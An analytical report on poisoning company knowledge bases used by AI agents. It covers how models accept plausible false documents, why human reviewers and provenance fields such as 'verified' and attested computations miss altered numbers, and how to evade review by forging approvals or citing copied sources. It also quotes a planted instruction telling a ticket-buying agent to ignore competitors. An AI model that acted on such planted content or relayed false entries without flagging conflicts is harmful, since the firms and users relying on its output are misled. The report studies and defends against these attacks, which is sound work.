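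In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Then they supplied a document that argued for a wrong answer. In most cases the models gave that wrong answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more often than the others.

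Only about a third of the answers mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's prior knowledge. With Gemini and the two open models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would get no warning. In a second experiment, the models did realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Luo and colleagues gave the models no special instructions, so a firm could probably raise these rates by instructing its models to report conflicts.

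Level 2 is therefore weaker than Park and colleagues suggest. A model can use what it knows to reject a false claim, but it often accepts the claim anyway if the document is plausible.

### Where the three example entries fall

The false description of order amounts is at level 3 for an agent that sees only the knowledge base and the orders table. An amount of $100 looks the same whether or not it includes tax, and training can't have taught the model which convention this firm uses. If the agent can also see what customers paid, the claim moves to level 1, because a card payment of $120 for a $100 order shows that the stored amount excludes tax. The agent still has to compare the two amounts, and nothing prompts it to do so because its query runs without an error.

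The lag limit is partly at level 2. A capable model can recognize that switching to a replica can lose recent changes, and it may treat 500 seconds as unusually long. Given the order rate, it can also calculate how many orders are at risk. But the firm decides how many orders it is prepared to lose, and neither the logs nor a textbook contains that number. If an attacker wrote 30 seconds instead of 500, up to 1,200 orders would be at risk, six times as many as under the true rule. That version of the claim is at level 3 because few models or engineers would treat the number as suspicious.

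The usual churn formula is a convention, so a model that overruled this entry because it had read that formula many times would also overrule firms that really had chosen to divide by the closing count. Past reports could show which count the firm used. If it published 10.0% instead of 8.3% for the month in the example, it was using the starting count at the time. The firm's past practice is then at level 1, but whether it has since changed the formula stays at level 3 unless the agent can find a record of the decision.

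Most private company facts share this difficulty. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model can't reliably infer an organisation's procedures from general training. In its example, a business customer asks for a refund after a service outage. A sensible support agent might grant it immediately, but the company's policy requires a different remedy first. If someone falsified that policy to allow immediate refunds, the false version would fit the model's general knowledge better than the true one.

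Better models will not solve this by themselves. The seven recent vulnerabilities in Park and colleagues' study have been public for a while, so a model trained on later data would probably reject some of the same false claims, as Opus 4.6 did with Redis. A firm's lag limit will never become public in that way. A stronger model can make better use of the records it can open, but if a rule exists on only one page, the model has no other record to check it against.

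## What human reviewers catch and miss

The engineer who chose a database's lag limit can spot a false value that a model would miss if it found only one page on database failure. This is the main reason to have people approve entries before agents use them. How much their review helps depends on whether they judge if a text looks odd, if it fits what they already know, or if it is true, which requires checking it against something other than the page.

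Suppose a firm's runbook should say to switch to the replica only if its lag is below 5 seconds, but a poisoned version says 500. The false line looks like any other in the runbook. A database specialist might find 500 seconds suspiciously long, but probably wouldn't question 30. To know that the limit is 5, a reviewer must remember the firm's decision or find a record of it. In two 2026 experiments on poisoned text, people judged only how a text looked or whether it fit what they knew. The evidence on reviewers who can look things up comes from Wikipedia.

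### Whether a text looks odd

Qian's fluent planted passages mostly got past a perplexity filter. Qian also had ten annotators with experience in language research rate 600 documents: 150 harmless ones, 150 from Qian's attack and 300 from two older attacks. The annotators scored each document from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, plausibility and suspiciousness. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was at least 4.

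| Documents | Flagged | Average suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 7.3% | 1.42 |
| Qian's attack | 14.7% | 1.94 |
| PoisonedRAG | 56.7% | 3.58 |
| The 2023 attack | 83.3% | 4.24 |

The plausibility score measured only how factual a passage sounded, so the annotators could do the whole task without checking whether the claims were true.

The older attacks leave garbled text, which the annotators often noticed, though the perplexity filter caught more of it. The comparison between the first two rows is less certain. Annotators flagged 11 of 150 documents in one and 22 of 150 in the other, and the p-value is about 0.064, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Qian cautions that a larger sample might show that people can tell the two groups apart. The annotators also rated the planted documents slightly less fluent (4.03 against 4.52), so they may have been reacting to awkward phrasing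 left over from the optimisation. A runbook with one changed number has no such awkwardness, so annotators would presumably flag it about as often as the true version.

In a smaller test, three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia judged whether 150 passages would survive the check that Wikipedia gives new pages. They expected 78% of Qian's passages to survive, 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of those from the 2023 attack. But the test included no genuine passages for comparison, so the 78% is hard to interpret. It would suggest that the volunteers could barely tell Qian's passages from real ones if they would have passed 80% of real passages, but not if they would have passed 99%.

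Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, tested how well people can spot Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles about things that don't exist. They paired 64 hoaxes that had gone undetected for at least a month with real articles, in 320 combinations. Paid raters had to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

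The researchers had chosen real articles that resembled the hoaxes in length, links and formatting, so appearance didn't help tell them apart. A program that used appearance alone scored 47%. The raters still relied on it, tending to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links, although the hoaxes in these pairs tended to be longer. The hoaxes they found hardest to identify were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. They correctly judged only 31% of the pairs that included a real article about DXMM, a radio station in the Philippines, perhaps because the article was very short and clumsily written.

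This bias would be harmful in a company wiki. Engineers often write true notes in a hurry, while an altered runbook keeps the headings and careful wording of the original, so a reviewer who goes by appearance will question the notes and pass the runbook.

### Whether it fits what the reader knows

Specialists can judge a text by more than its appearance. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) falsified medical reports while staying within the range of normal clinical disagreement, for example by changing how severe a finding was. Two doctoral candidates in medicine then tried to pick out the false texts from a pool of 200, as the researchers varied their number from 20 down to 2.

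They scored the readers by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are false, and recall is the share of false texts that the reader flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as:

F1 = 2*c* / (*f* + *p*)

Here *c* is the number of false texts the reader flags, *f* is the total number of texts the reader flags, and *p* is the number of false texts in the pool. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who finds no false texts scores 0.

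The average F1 fell from 0.49 with 20 false texts to 0.09 with 2. F1 falls as false texts become rarer even if the reader's judgement stays the same, though Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that experts struggle, especially when false texts are rare. The last column of this table gives the F1 calculated from the expected counts for an imaginary reader who always catches 60% of false texts and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones.

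| False texts among 200 | Reported F1 | F1 of the imaginary reader |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The match is close, so rarity alone could explain nearly all of the fall. The 60% and 10% are fitted values, because the paper gives neither precision nor recall. The bottom row also depends on very few texts. Each reader could have found one of the two false texts and wrongly flagged 20 genuine ones, or one reader could have found both and wrongly flagged 19 while the other found neither. Both cases give an average of 0.087.

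The readers showed some skill with an F1 of 0.49, since flagging half the pool at random would score about 0.17 when 20 texts were false. They also had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they knew the pool contained false texts and were looking for them.

The reviewers apparently didn't have the patients' X-rays, since the paper describes only a pool of texts. Whether a report should call a finding moderate or massive depends on the image. A reader with medical training can judge which findings are plausible, but can't tell what a particular patient's X-ray shows without seeing it. Likewise, a database specialist from another firm knows which lag limits are common but not which one this firm chose.

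### What Wikipedia's patrollers can look up

Wikipedia checks new articles more thoroughly. Trusted volunteers called patrollers look at each one, usually within an hour of its creation. Wikipedia encourages them to search the web, open the references and look at the author's past edits. Kumar and colleagues counted 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged and 2,692 that they let through, a catch rate of 83%.

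That isn't directly comparable with the raters' 66%, because patrollers see every hoax, including the silly ones, while the raters saw only hoaxes that had already lasted a month. The survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports that patrollers, like the raters, have approved long, well-referenced hoaxes.

Hoaxes that get past the first check on Wikipedia can last a long time. One that survived its first day had an 18% chance of surviving at least another year. The data cover only hoaxes that someone eventually found, so the true catch rate must be lower. The researchers' own detection program found an article about "Steve Moertel", a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, that had been on the site for almost seven years.

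The program scored 86% on the same pairs as the human raters. Its improvement over the 47% it scored on appearance came from information outside the text, such as the age of the author's account and whether other articles already mentioned the subject. About a quarter of the successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of legitimate articles. Account age is likely to help a company less, because an employee who alters a runbook probably has an account with years of honest edits.

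The Wikipedia figures also exclude the kind of falsehood closest to the altered runbook, a single false fact in a mostly correct article. Kumar and colleagues studied only articles that were false as a whole, because Wikipedia has no way to tag individual false facts. Their example is the claim that people had suspected the journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Patrollers can expose an invented entrepreneur by searching for him and finding nothing, but a search for the firm's database will return plenty of genuine material that may not mention the lag limit. The catch rate for altered numbers is therefore probably well below 83%.

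### When nearly every entry is true

Even a fairly good reviewer will produce mostly false alarms if false entries are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 entries in a knowledge base are false, and that a reviewer catches half of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

- Correct alarms: 50% of 10 = 5
- False alarms: 10% of 9,990 = 999

About one alarm in 200 is correct. At five minutes each, investigating all 1,004 alarms would take 84 hours, and five false entries would still be in the knowledge base. These rates aren't too pessimistic, because the hypothetical reader who matched the medical results caught only slightly more false texts and raised false alarms just as often.

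Catching more of the false entries hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. If a reviewer caught all 10 but still flagged 10% of the true entries, about 1% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the reviewer in the example could flag only 5 true entries, or about one in 2,000. Reviewers are unlikely to manage that by judging how a page reads; they would have to know the answer or look it up.

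The ratio of false alarms to real problems also wears reviewers down. An engineer who has investigated 200 alarms and found one real problem has good reason to spend less time on the next one. Some lapses happen even when the task is easy. Kumar and colleagues showed raters pairs of articles, each with one hoax and one real article. One pair in every three was a test in which the hoax was obvious because the real article was about a country. Raters failed 8% of these tests despite being told they wouldn't be paid if they got them wrong, though some may have been clicking at random.

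Human review becomes harder as the volume of content grows. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of Wikipedia hoaxes for training detectors, describes manual quality inspection as typically backlogged. If an agent writes ten thousand entries overnight, a person spending five minutes on each will need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them.

### Using a reviewer's time better

Four changes to the review procedure should help: showing reviewers only what has changed, choosing reviewers who know the system, requiring evidence for each altered number, and adding a second approver where mistakes would do serious harm. None of the experiments above tested these changes, so the support for them is mainly reasoning, with some examples from practice.

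A reviewer who reads a whole runbook has to notice one changed number among a hundred words. A diff displays the old and new text together, so the reviewer can see that 5 has become 500. Delphina, whose product answers questions from a knowledge base, describes a queue of proposed changes with a diff for each edit, and a policy that sets who must approve each change.

This also raises the base rate of false content. If staff make 1,000 changes in a year and 10 of them are false, the reviewer from the earlier example raises 5 correct alarms and 99 false ones, instead of 999. Each alarm is also easier to resolve, because the author has just made the change and should be able to explain it.

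A diff can also narrow the reviewer's attention too much. Astro's *Intro to reviewing PRs*, a guide for reviewers of a software project's documentation, warns that existing text anchors reviewers, who then fix individual words and miss larger problems. Someone who sees only the changed line may not notice that another page contradicts it. If an author reformats 300 lines and changes one limit in the same edit, the changed limit is again hard to spot, so a firm should require separate approval for formatting and content. Where users replace a document by uploading a new file, as with Azure's agent, someone has to set up the diff.

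**Asking the system's owner.** The person who runs the database may know that the limit is 5, and the finance team should know which customer count goes into churn. They can check a number against a specific memory, not just a general sense of what is normal. They should therefore catch more false content and raise fewer false alarms, and the second benefit matters more given the base rate. However, they can misremember, and they may have left the firm. An owner may also have planted the change, so nobody should approve their own edits.

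Requiring a source for each altered number would probably stop some careless fabrications. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) found that hoaxes generally have fewer links to outside pages than other new articles. But a reference that nobody opens can make a false page more convincing, as it did for the well-referenced hoaxes, so the reviewer has to open the source and find the number in it.

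The right check depends on the entry. A reviewer can settle the tax question with a card payment and use a past report to see which churn formula the firm was using, but should also look for a record of any later change. No test can settle the lag limit, so the reviewer has to get the decision from the people who made it. Programs can run some of these checks, which leaves reviewers more time for those that require a phone call.

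**Adding a second approver.** According to its guide, the YDB database project has a primary reviewer check each documentation change, then a final reviewer double-check it with the same checklist. If each reviewer independently catches half of the false changes and either can block one, together they catch 7.5 of the 10 on average, but their false alarms also rise from 99 to about 188. Two people using the same checklist may well miss the same things, and if the second misses everything the first missed, the pair still catches only 5. It would be better for one reviewer to judge the change from knowledge of the system and the other to open the source.

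The extra work is worthwhile only for entries that can do serious damage, such as the 50 in the earlier example that govern database failures or published figures. Some of that risk depends on when an agent acts. Google's *AI in SRE* describes how the company uses agents to keep its services running, with a risk assessment of each proposed action based on current conditions. Taking a group of servers out of use may be safe normally but dangerous at a regional peak. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a runbook in advance can't know how far behind the replica will be when the database fails. The firm therefore needs a second approval just before the switch to the replica, and the request should show both the runbook's rule and the current lag. Microsoft's sample approval request would not be enough because it leaves out the runbook.

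Reviewers may also defer to a machine, a tendency known as automation bias. The engineer in Amazon's account of its outage may have done this. Correct details in a false diagnosis, like the server version that one agent looked up, could make reviewers more likely to defer. It is probably safer for them to read the change and its source before a model's recommendation.

### RunLore's bet on review

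RunLore, an open-source agent that investigates faults in a company's systems, is designed to rely on human review. After each new investigation, it posts the likely cause to the team's chat and drafts a knowledge base entry as a pull request, a proposed file change that takes effect only when a person merges it. When the same fault returns, the agent can answer from the merged entry instead of investigating again. In the developers' example, this took 8,289 tokens instead of 131,354. This shortcut makes a false entry more dangerous, because the agent skips most of the work that might have exposed it.

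The developers raise the obvious objection themselves. If a team had no time to document incidents yesterday, who will review machine-written drafts tomorrow? They call their reliance on review a deliberate bet, and they try to improve the odds by limiting the number of drafts:

- A known incident produces no draft, and the agent drops duplicates.
- If a draft about the incident is already open, the agent adds a comment to it.
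- A new draft needs a confidence of at least 0.75 and supporting evidence. It must also identify a related change or suggest an action.

Another component keeps drafts out of the decision queue until the incident is resolved, according to RunLore's package documentation. This is a good idea because by then the reviewer may know what fixed the fault.

These limits should reduce fatigue, but they don't check whether a draft is true. The confidence threshold removes drafts with low confidence scores, but a convincing false explanation, such as one planted in a log, can produce a draft with a high score, so a short queue could still contain the errors that are hardest to spot.

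The developers also suggest having an agent compare the draft with what the engineer found during the incident, so that the engineer keeps "the decision — not the line-by-line reading". An optional tool called kb-steward goes through the queue and recommends merging, refining or closing each draft. This should work well for duplicates and missing details, but line-by-line reading is where a person could help catch a false number. Few engineers will read the next draft closely after seeing 40 sound recommendations to merge.

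RunLore's *kbvalidate* (2026), the package that decides whether an entry may be merged, checks only the entry's structure. A model can also assess whether the stated cause explains the symptom, but its assessment never blocks a merge, and the software skips this step if no model is available. Keeping the assessment advisory is defensible, since a model that could block merges would also block sound entries. But it means that only the person who merges can stop a well-formed false entry at this stage, and the agent will later present the resolution as human-reviewed.

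An entry must pass more checks before the agent reuses it. It must concern the same part of the system and match the incident clearly better than any other entry. A model then tries to refute the answer, which can lower the stated confidence but never raise it. In the developers' example, confidence fell from 92% to 78%. If this check can't run, the agent investigates from scratch.

The developers say their test suite includes a poisoned entry, "proving a bad entry is rejected at recall time". According to the documentation of *eval* (2026), RunLore's testing package, the developers store what each tool returned during an incident, supply some entries, and specify what should happen. For example, the agent should never use the entry, or it should use it and then withdraw the answer after the check. A pass therefore shows only that the software handled one bad entry correctly with one fixed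 set of evidence, not how often it would catch others. No human reviewer takes part. If the bad entry were the false lag limit, the stored evidence might show how far behind the replica was, but probably not how much lag the firm accepts.

RunLore also treats an entry as more reliable if it keeps resolving incidents. This is sensible for most errors but could backfire with this one. As long as the lag stays under 5 seconds, the true and false limits lead to the same switch, so each success would make the false entry look more reliable. The entry might not fail until it causes a switch that loses thousands of orders.

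RunLore hasn't reached version 1.0, and all these descriptions come from its developers. They publish nightly test results for the agent's diagnoses, but their overview doesn't report how many drafts reviewers reject or how many errors reviewers miss. A firm could measure this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, much as Kumar and colleagues mixed test pairs in with the real ones, and making sure that nobody can merge them. It would need a fair number of these drafts, because even if reviewers caught all of 20, at 95% confidence they could still be missing up to 14% of errors of that kind.

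## What a record of sources and approvals proves

Someone who opens the churn page a month after its review didn't see what the reviewer checked. That reader, often an agent, has only the entry's provenance, a record such as a name, a date and perhaps a link to a finance report. People use this record to support four claims: that nobody has altered the text, that a certain person wrote it, that a certain person approved it, and that it is true. The first three can all hold for a runbook that gives an incorrect lag limit of 500 seconds.

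### Checksums, signatures, histories and citations

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing "5" to "500" in the runbook produces a different checksum, so a firm that saved the old one can compare the two and tell that the file changed. The firm has to store the saved checksum where the people who edit runbooks can't replace it, since anyone can compute a checksum for the altered text.

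To create a digital signature, the signer's program combines the text with a secret private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. SFO Museum's *Asserting claims* (2026) describes signing the embeddings it publishes (the kind of vectors that RAG systems search) so that people can tell whether anyone has tampered with them after download.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed this exact text. The signer needn't have written it, since a manager can sign a page that a contractor or a model drafted. The signer may also be unqualified to judge the content. A finance director's signature on a database runbook, for example, would be very weak evidence that the runbook is correct. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, lets a program confirm that signed content is unmodified, but leaves it to local policy whether the signer was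 appropriate for the purpose. The IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for signed records of what AI systems did, states that a verified receipt does not prove that the model's output was correct.

Version history records how a file changed over time. Google designed its Open Knowledge Format so that entries can sit in version control alongside a firm's code, which usually means Git. Git gives each saved change, or commit, an identifier computed roughly like this:

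id(*n*) = H(files(*n*), id(*n* − 1), author, date, message)

Here H is a checksum function and *n* counts the commits. Each identifier depends on the one before, so rewriting an old version changes every later identifier, and anyone with an earlier copy can see the mismatch. The history is therefore good evidence of which commit turned 5 into 500, but weaker evidence of who made that commit, because plain Git records whatever author name the committer types. The IETF's *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), another draft, would have people and organisations sign the files in a commit, and would give AI models a separate slot that can't hold a person's name. Most firms will instead rely on their hosting service's log of which account uploaded the change. That log can't distinguish an employee from someone who has stolen the employee's password.

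| Record | Unaltered? | Who wrote it? | Who approved it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Yes, since someone computed it, if it is stored safely | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, since signing | Only which key signed it | Only if the signed statement is an approval | No |
| Version history | Shows each change, unless someone has rewritten it | Which account, if the service checks logins | Which account accepted the change | No |
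| Citation | No | No | No | Only if the source supports the claim and is itself right |

The *Content Credentials* specification from C2PA, an industry group that works on the origin of media files, describes its signed statements as "trust signals" that a person can use when judging a file. That description also roughly fits everything in the table.

### What the Open Knowledge Format records

Version 0.1 of the format, from June 2026, had no field for approvals. Version 0.2 followed on 24 July and more than doubled the specification, from 451 lines to about 1,000. It added these optional fields to the block at the top of each entry:

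| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| sources | What the entry derives from, optionally with each source's author, date of last change and usage count |
| generated | Who or what produced the current text, and when it last meaningfully changed |
| verified | Who or what has confirmed the entry, and when |
| stale_after | The date after which someone should check it again |
| status | Draft, stable or deprecated (an empty field means stable) |

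The churn entry from the earlier example might begin as follows:

```
type: Metric
title: Monthly churn
status: stable
generated: { by: human:analyst, at: 2026-09-01T10:00:00Z }
verified:
  - { by: human:finance_director, at: 2026-09-03T09:00:00Z }
stale_after: 2026-12-31T00:00:00Z
sources:
  - { id: q2, resource: reports/2026-q2.md }
```

A program that reads the entry assigns it one of three labels based on the "verified" field. docs.rs' *okf 0.2.6*, which documents a free tool independent of Google, gives the rule most explicitly. An entry is human-reviewed if at least one name in the field starts with "human:", machine-confirmed if the field lists only automated processes or agents, and unverified if the field is empty. The churn entry is labeled human-reviewed.

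Under the rule, an intern's approval counts as much as the finance director's, and any machine check counts, whatever it covers. McVeety and Hormati intend "verified" to record that an entry has been confirmed against its sources or the thing it describes. But the workflow that the docs.rs page suggests for every proposed change checks only formatting, conformance to the format and broken links. If a firm used that workflow to fill in the "verified" field, any false entry that passed those checks would count as machine-confirmed.

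Google chose not to store a credibility score, reasoning that scores are subjective and soon out of date. This seems right, because a reader can check a name and a date but not a score. But the raw signals can mislead too. McVeety and Hormati suggest that a reader would naturally trust a source more if it is heavily used, recently updated and written by someone with authority. An altered churn page could meet all three tests, since the whole firm uses it, someone has just updated it, and its header still names the finance team.

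The labels are advisory, so software that follows the format doesn't reject an entry for being unverified, though a firm can add its own filter. In Google's sample files, an executive dashboard shows only human-reviewed metrics, and the revenue definition qualifies because the VP of Finance has verified it. Such a filter may take extra work to build. According to the trade publication PPC Land, searches in Google's Knowledge Catalog can't select entries by the "verified" field, so a program has to fetch each full record and check the field itself.

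Fields can also disappear when entries move between systems. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026), an independent review updated in October, lists the header fields kept by kcmd, a tool that copies entries into the catalog. The list includes "generated" and "sources" but not "verified", "status" or "stale_after". An approved entry would arrive as unverified, which is inconvenient but safe. A deprecated entry would arrive with no status, and the format treats a missing status as stable, so the sample retailer's old gross margin formula could look current.

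### Approvals that outlast the text

Suppose a contractor changes "start" to "end" in the churn formula in October but doesn't change the header. The entry still counts as human-reviewed because the finance director's name remains in the "verified" field.

The published rule for the labels doesn't use dates, so content can change after a check and keep its label. docs.rs' *okf 0.2.0*, which documents an earlier version of the same tool, shows this in its sample output. Someone confirmed a revenue computation on 25 June and its content changed on 28 June, but the tool still reports it as human-reviewed. A profit computation in the same output changed two days after its automated check and is still labeled machine-confirmed. The tool marks it as stale, but only because its expiry date has passed.

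A firm can write its own rule to ignore any approval older than the text. Checking approvals against the "generated" date would catch honest edits, which update that date. But a contractor who edits the file by hand can leave the September date in place, so the rule should take the text's date from the version history.

Merging entries causes a similar problem. The tool's merge command combines two entries and, according to the docs.rs page, their approvals. If the finance director approved one entry and nobody checked the other, the combined entry still counts as human-reviewed.

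The contractor could also record an approval that never happened. The "verified" field is ordinary text in the same file as the formula, so anyone who can change the formula can also change the field. PPC Land notes that the format has no authentication, authorisation or signing. That is reasonable for a file format, since a text file can't check anyone's identity, but it means that "human-reviewed" shows only that someone typed a human's name. The label is better evidence of review if the system around the file controls who can add it.

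Even without an attacker, a page may be marked "verified" without a second person having looked at it. *SOP*, the procedure for a small wiki of research notes, has an AI agent read the original paper, check the page against it, correct the page and then mark it as verified. Reading the paper is a real check, but the same agent edits the text and approves the result. specification.website's *Open Knowledge Format (OKF) bundle* (2026) takes a more careful approach. The site publishes its own pages in the format but leaves out "generated" and "verified" because it has no page-by-page records of who wrote or checked what. That omission is more useful to readers than a guess. The site also warns publishers against inferring verification from a maintainer's general approval.

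Tying each approval to the exact text would fix most of this:

approval = signature of (checksum of the entry, approver, date)

If anyone changes "start" to "end", the entry's checksum no longer matches the one in the approval, and the approval lapses even if nobody notices the edit. The checksum should cover the body and all of the header except the approval itself. Otherwise someone could hide the approved formula from readers by marking it as deprecated, without changing the formula. Lemma, a software vendor, has released an open-source extension that attaches to entries proof of who issued them and that they haven't been altered, without changing Google's specification. A firm that doesn't want to manage keys can have its server fill in the "verified" field after an approver logs in, and refuse changes to that field from anyone else.

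Even correcting a typo cancels the approval. That would be a nuisance for 10,000 entries, but it is tolerable for the 50 high-risk ones in the earlier example.

Expiry dates limit the damage from an edit that nobody notices. In Guru, a company wiki product, each page has a named verifier, and the approval can lapse after an interval such as 30 or 90 days. With a 30-day interval, someone would look at the altered churn formula again within a month. With the expiry date in the sample header, the formula would stay in use from October until the end of December. The right interval depends on the subject. Slobodan Manić, who filled in these fields for his own website, says in Search Engine Journal's *Open Knowledge Format v0.2 Adds A Trust Layer* that he gave a fast-changing topic three months and a stable one a year.

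### What an attested computation attests

Version 0.2 also added a type of entry called an attested computation, which deals with a different failure. An agent asked for a revenue figure may write its own query instead of using the approved one. An attested computation contains the approved query, with gaps for values such as the year, and works in three steps:

1. The agent fills in the gaps and may not change anything else.
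2. A program called the executor runs the query and returns a receipt with the job number, the query it actually ran and the result.
3. A second program, the attester, compares the receipt with the approved query and with the figure about to be shown.

The attester doesn't use a language model. The attester in Google's sample removes comments, normalizes spacing, converts known keywords to uppercase, and fails the run if the two queries still differ. An added filter or a different table therefore makes the run fail, and the dashboard then doesn't show the figure.

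For the month in the earlier churn example, the possible outcomes are:

| Approved formula in the knowledge base | Formula the agent ran | Churn | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ÷ start (true) | Lost ÷ start | 10.0% | Passes |
| Lost ÷ start (true) | Lost ÷ end | 8.3% | Fails |
| Lost ÷ end (false) | Lost ÷ end | 8.3% | Passes |
| Lost ÷ end (false) | Lost ÷ start | 10.0% | Fails |

In the last row, the agent calculates churn correctly, but the dashboard withholds the answer because the attester enforces the approved formula, even when that formula is false.

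McVeety and Hormati acknowledge this limit. In their scheme, the "verified" field covers whether a definition matches company policy, while attestation covers whether one run followed the definition. They note that a run that follows a stale definition can still pass attestation. They also write that the check fails if someone swaps the computation file, but this is true only if the attester has a copy of the original that the same person can't replace. In the sample, the attester's code is in the same folder tree as the entries. A firm that copies this layout should give that code and the approved queries much tighter write permissions than ordinary pages.

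The values a caller supplies need checking as well as the code. One docs.rs example calculates mileage expenses using a rate per mile that the caller can set, with a default of 0.67. A claim for 100 miles comes to $67 at the default rate and $76 if someone enters 0.76, and both runs follow the formula. The sample attester is named "verify_rate", so it presumably compares the rate with an approved value, but an attester that only compared code would pass both runs.

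Attestation doesn't cover what the data mean, either. Suppose an analyst believed the false note that amounts in the orders table include tax, and so wrote a revenue query that divides every amount by 1.2. If that query were approved, it would understate revenue and still pass attestation every time.

### Sources that don't support the claim

A false entry can end up citing its own copy. Suppose an agent reads the altered churn formula in October and repeats it in a new page of answers for the board. In December, a colleague notices that the churn page gives no source for its formula and adds the board page as the source. The churn page now has a credible-looking source, even though the agent copied the board page's formula from the churn page.

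If the board page lists the churn page among its sources, a program can find the loop. The docs.rs tool can already follow sources that are themselves entries, so it needs only a small addition to detect a chain that returns to its starting point. Many copies record no source, so this check can't find their loops. Dates can still help, because a page first written in November can't be the origin of a formula that was in use in October. The version history is the best place to look, since the earliest commit containing the closing-count formula leads to the contractor's edit.

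A false claim can also gain a respectable source outside a firm, where the firm has no version history to search. A journal paper, for example, cited bixonimania, an invented disease.

In other cases the source is real and independent but doesn't support the entry. The contractor who altered the formula can leave the link to the second-quarter report in the header. The finance team did write that report, and the link will pass a link checker. Anyone who opens the report and redoes the division will see that it used the opening count. The format makes this check easier than a list of references at the bottom of a page would, because it ties each footnote to a particular source, so a reader knows which document is supposed to support which sentence. But the format can't make anyone open the document, and it doesn't require a source. The mileage example is machine-confirmed but lists no source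 for the 0.67 rate, which determines how much people are paid.

### Restricting, tracing and withdrawing entries

Provenance is more useful for controlling who changes the knowledge base and for cleaning up afterwards, because both tasks depend on accounts, dates and links, which a firm can record reliably.

Limiting write access leaves an attacker fewer accounts to target and an investigator fewer to examine. If 400 employees can edit the churn definition, an attacker needs only one of their passwords to change it. The firm can instead let everyone propose changes but allow only six people to approve them, and never their own. Agents should have separate accounts that can write drafts but not approve them. Otherwise, the notes an agent saves after each task have the same standing as the finance team's definitions. These limits don't stop a dishonest approver, or an honest one who accepts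 a false change after a careless look.

When someone finds that the churn formula is wrong, the history shows which account changed it and when. The firm can then review that account's other edits and follow source links to entries that relied on the false one. The procedure in *SOP* follows links this way for ordinary mistakes. After correcting the notes on a study, the agent makes the same correction on every page that cites the study in a footnote. Following links misses copies without a footnote, so the firm should also search for the formula itself, in several wordings.

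The same dates show which decisions to revisit. If the edit was made on 10 October and reversed on 15 December, the firm needs to recalculate the churn figures its agents produced between those dates, but not September's.

Marking a false entry as deprecated leaves the text in place and relies on every reader to check the status field. Under the stricter documentation policy of the blockchain project Optimism, maintainers remove or replace recommendations that no longer hold up instead of leaving them in place with a warning, and they take down curated pages they can no longer verify. Removal is better for poisoned entries. The firm should keep a copy for the investigation in a place that agents can't search.

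Deleting the file may not be enough, because most RAG systems search an index of passages and vectors built earlier from the files, and the index often stores its own copy of the text. Until a program updates the index or someone deletes the passages from it directly, a search can return the withdrawn formula and an agent can use it. If the index updates every night at 2 a.m. and the firm deletes the page at 9 a.m., the false formula stays available for another 17 hours. A change of status has the same delay if the index keeps a copy of that field. Signing the index, as SFO Museum does with its vectors, doesn't prevent this, because the signature on a withdrawn passage is still valid.

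A firm should therefore be able to remove a single entry from the index without waiting for the nightly run. It should then ask the system about churn, check which passages it retrieves, and repeat the test after the next rebuild in case another copy of the file has restored the old text. It should also remove and retest saved answers and any notes into which agents have copied the formula.

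## Checking entries against independent evidence

An entry's wording and approvals won't reveal that it is false. To find and withdraw false entries, a firm has to check them against independent evidence, meaning evidence that the entry's author could not have written or altered. For example, it can check a wiki page about order amounts against a card company's record of what a customer paid, but usually not against a second wiki page, which the same author could have edited.

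### Fact-checking as a security measure

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that agents must check facts to be secure. He compares two messages that a ticket-buying agent might find on a website. One offers tickets for £100 and instructs the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other offers tickets at the same price and promises a 90% refund after three days. A filter for hidden commands could catch the first message, but the second contains only information. If the refund promise is a lie, the second message is what Schlichtkrull calls an attack by content, and the agent still pays the same person the same £100.

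An agent's job is to find information and act on it, so it can't protect itself by ignoring what it reads. It also can't tell from the wording whether a claim is true. It has to look for other evidence about the claim and its source, as professional fact-checkers do. Researchers have been trying to automate fact-checking for over a decade, and Schlichtkrull proposes using their methods to protect agents.

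One study tested 19 models on 60 scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, for example about a charity or an investment. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. The study then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

| Help given to the model | Misleading documents passed on, average | Range across models |
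|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62–98% |
| Refutation | 39% | 3–77% |
| Warning about the source | 15% | 0–50% |
| Both | 5% | 0–32% |

So most models will use good evidence when given it. The test doesn't show that they can find it, because Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings. The test also used only attacks, 60 documents in all, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The smallest Llama model relayed only 3% of documents after a refutation, which could reflect good judgement or excessive caution.

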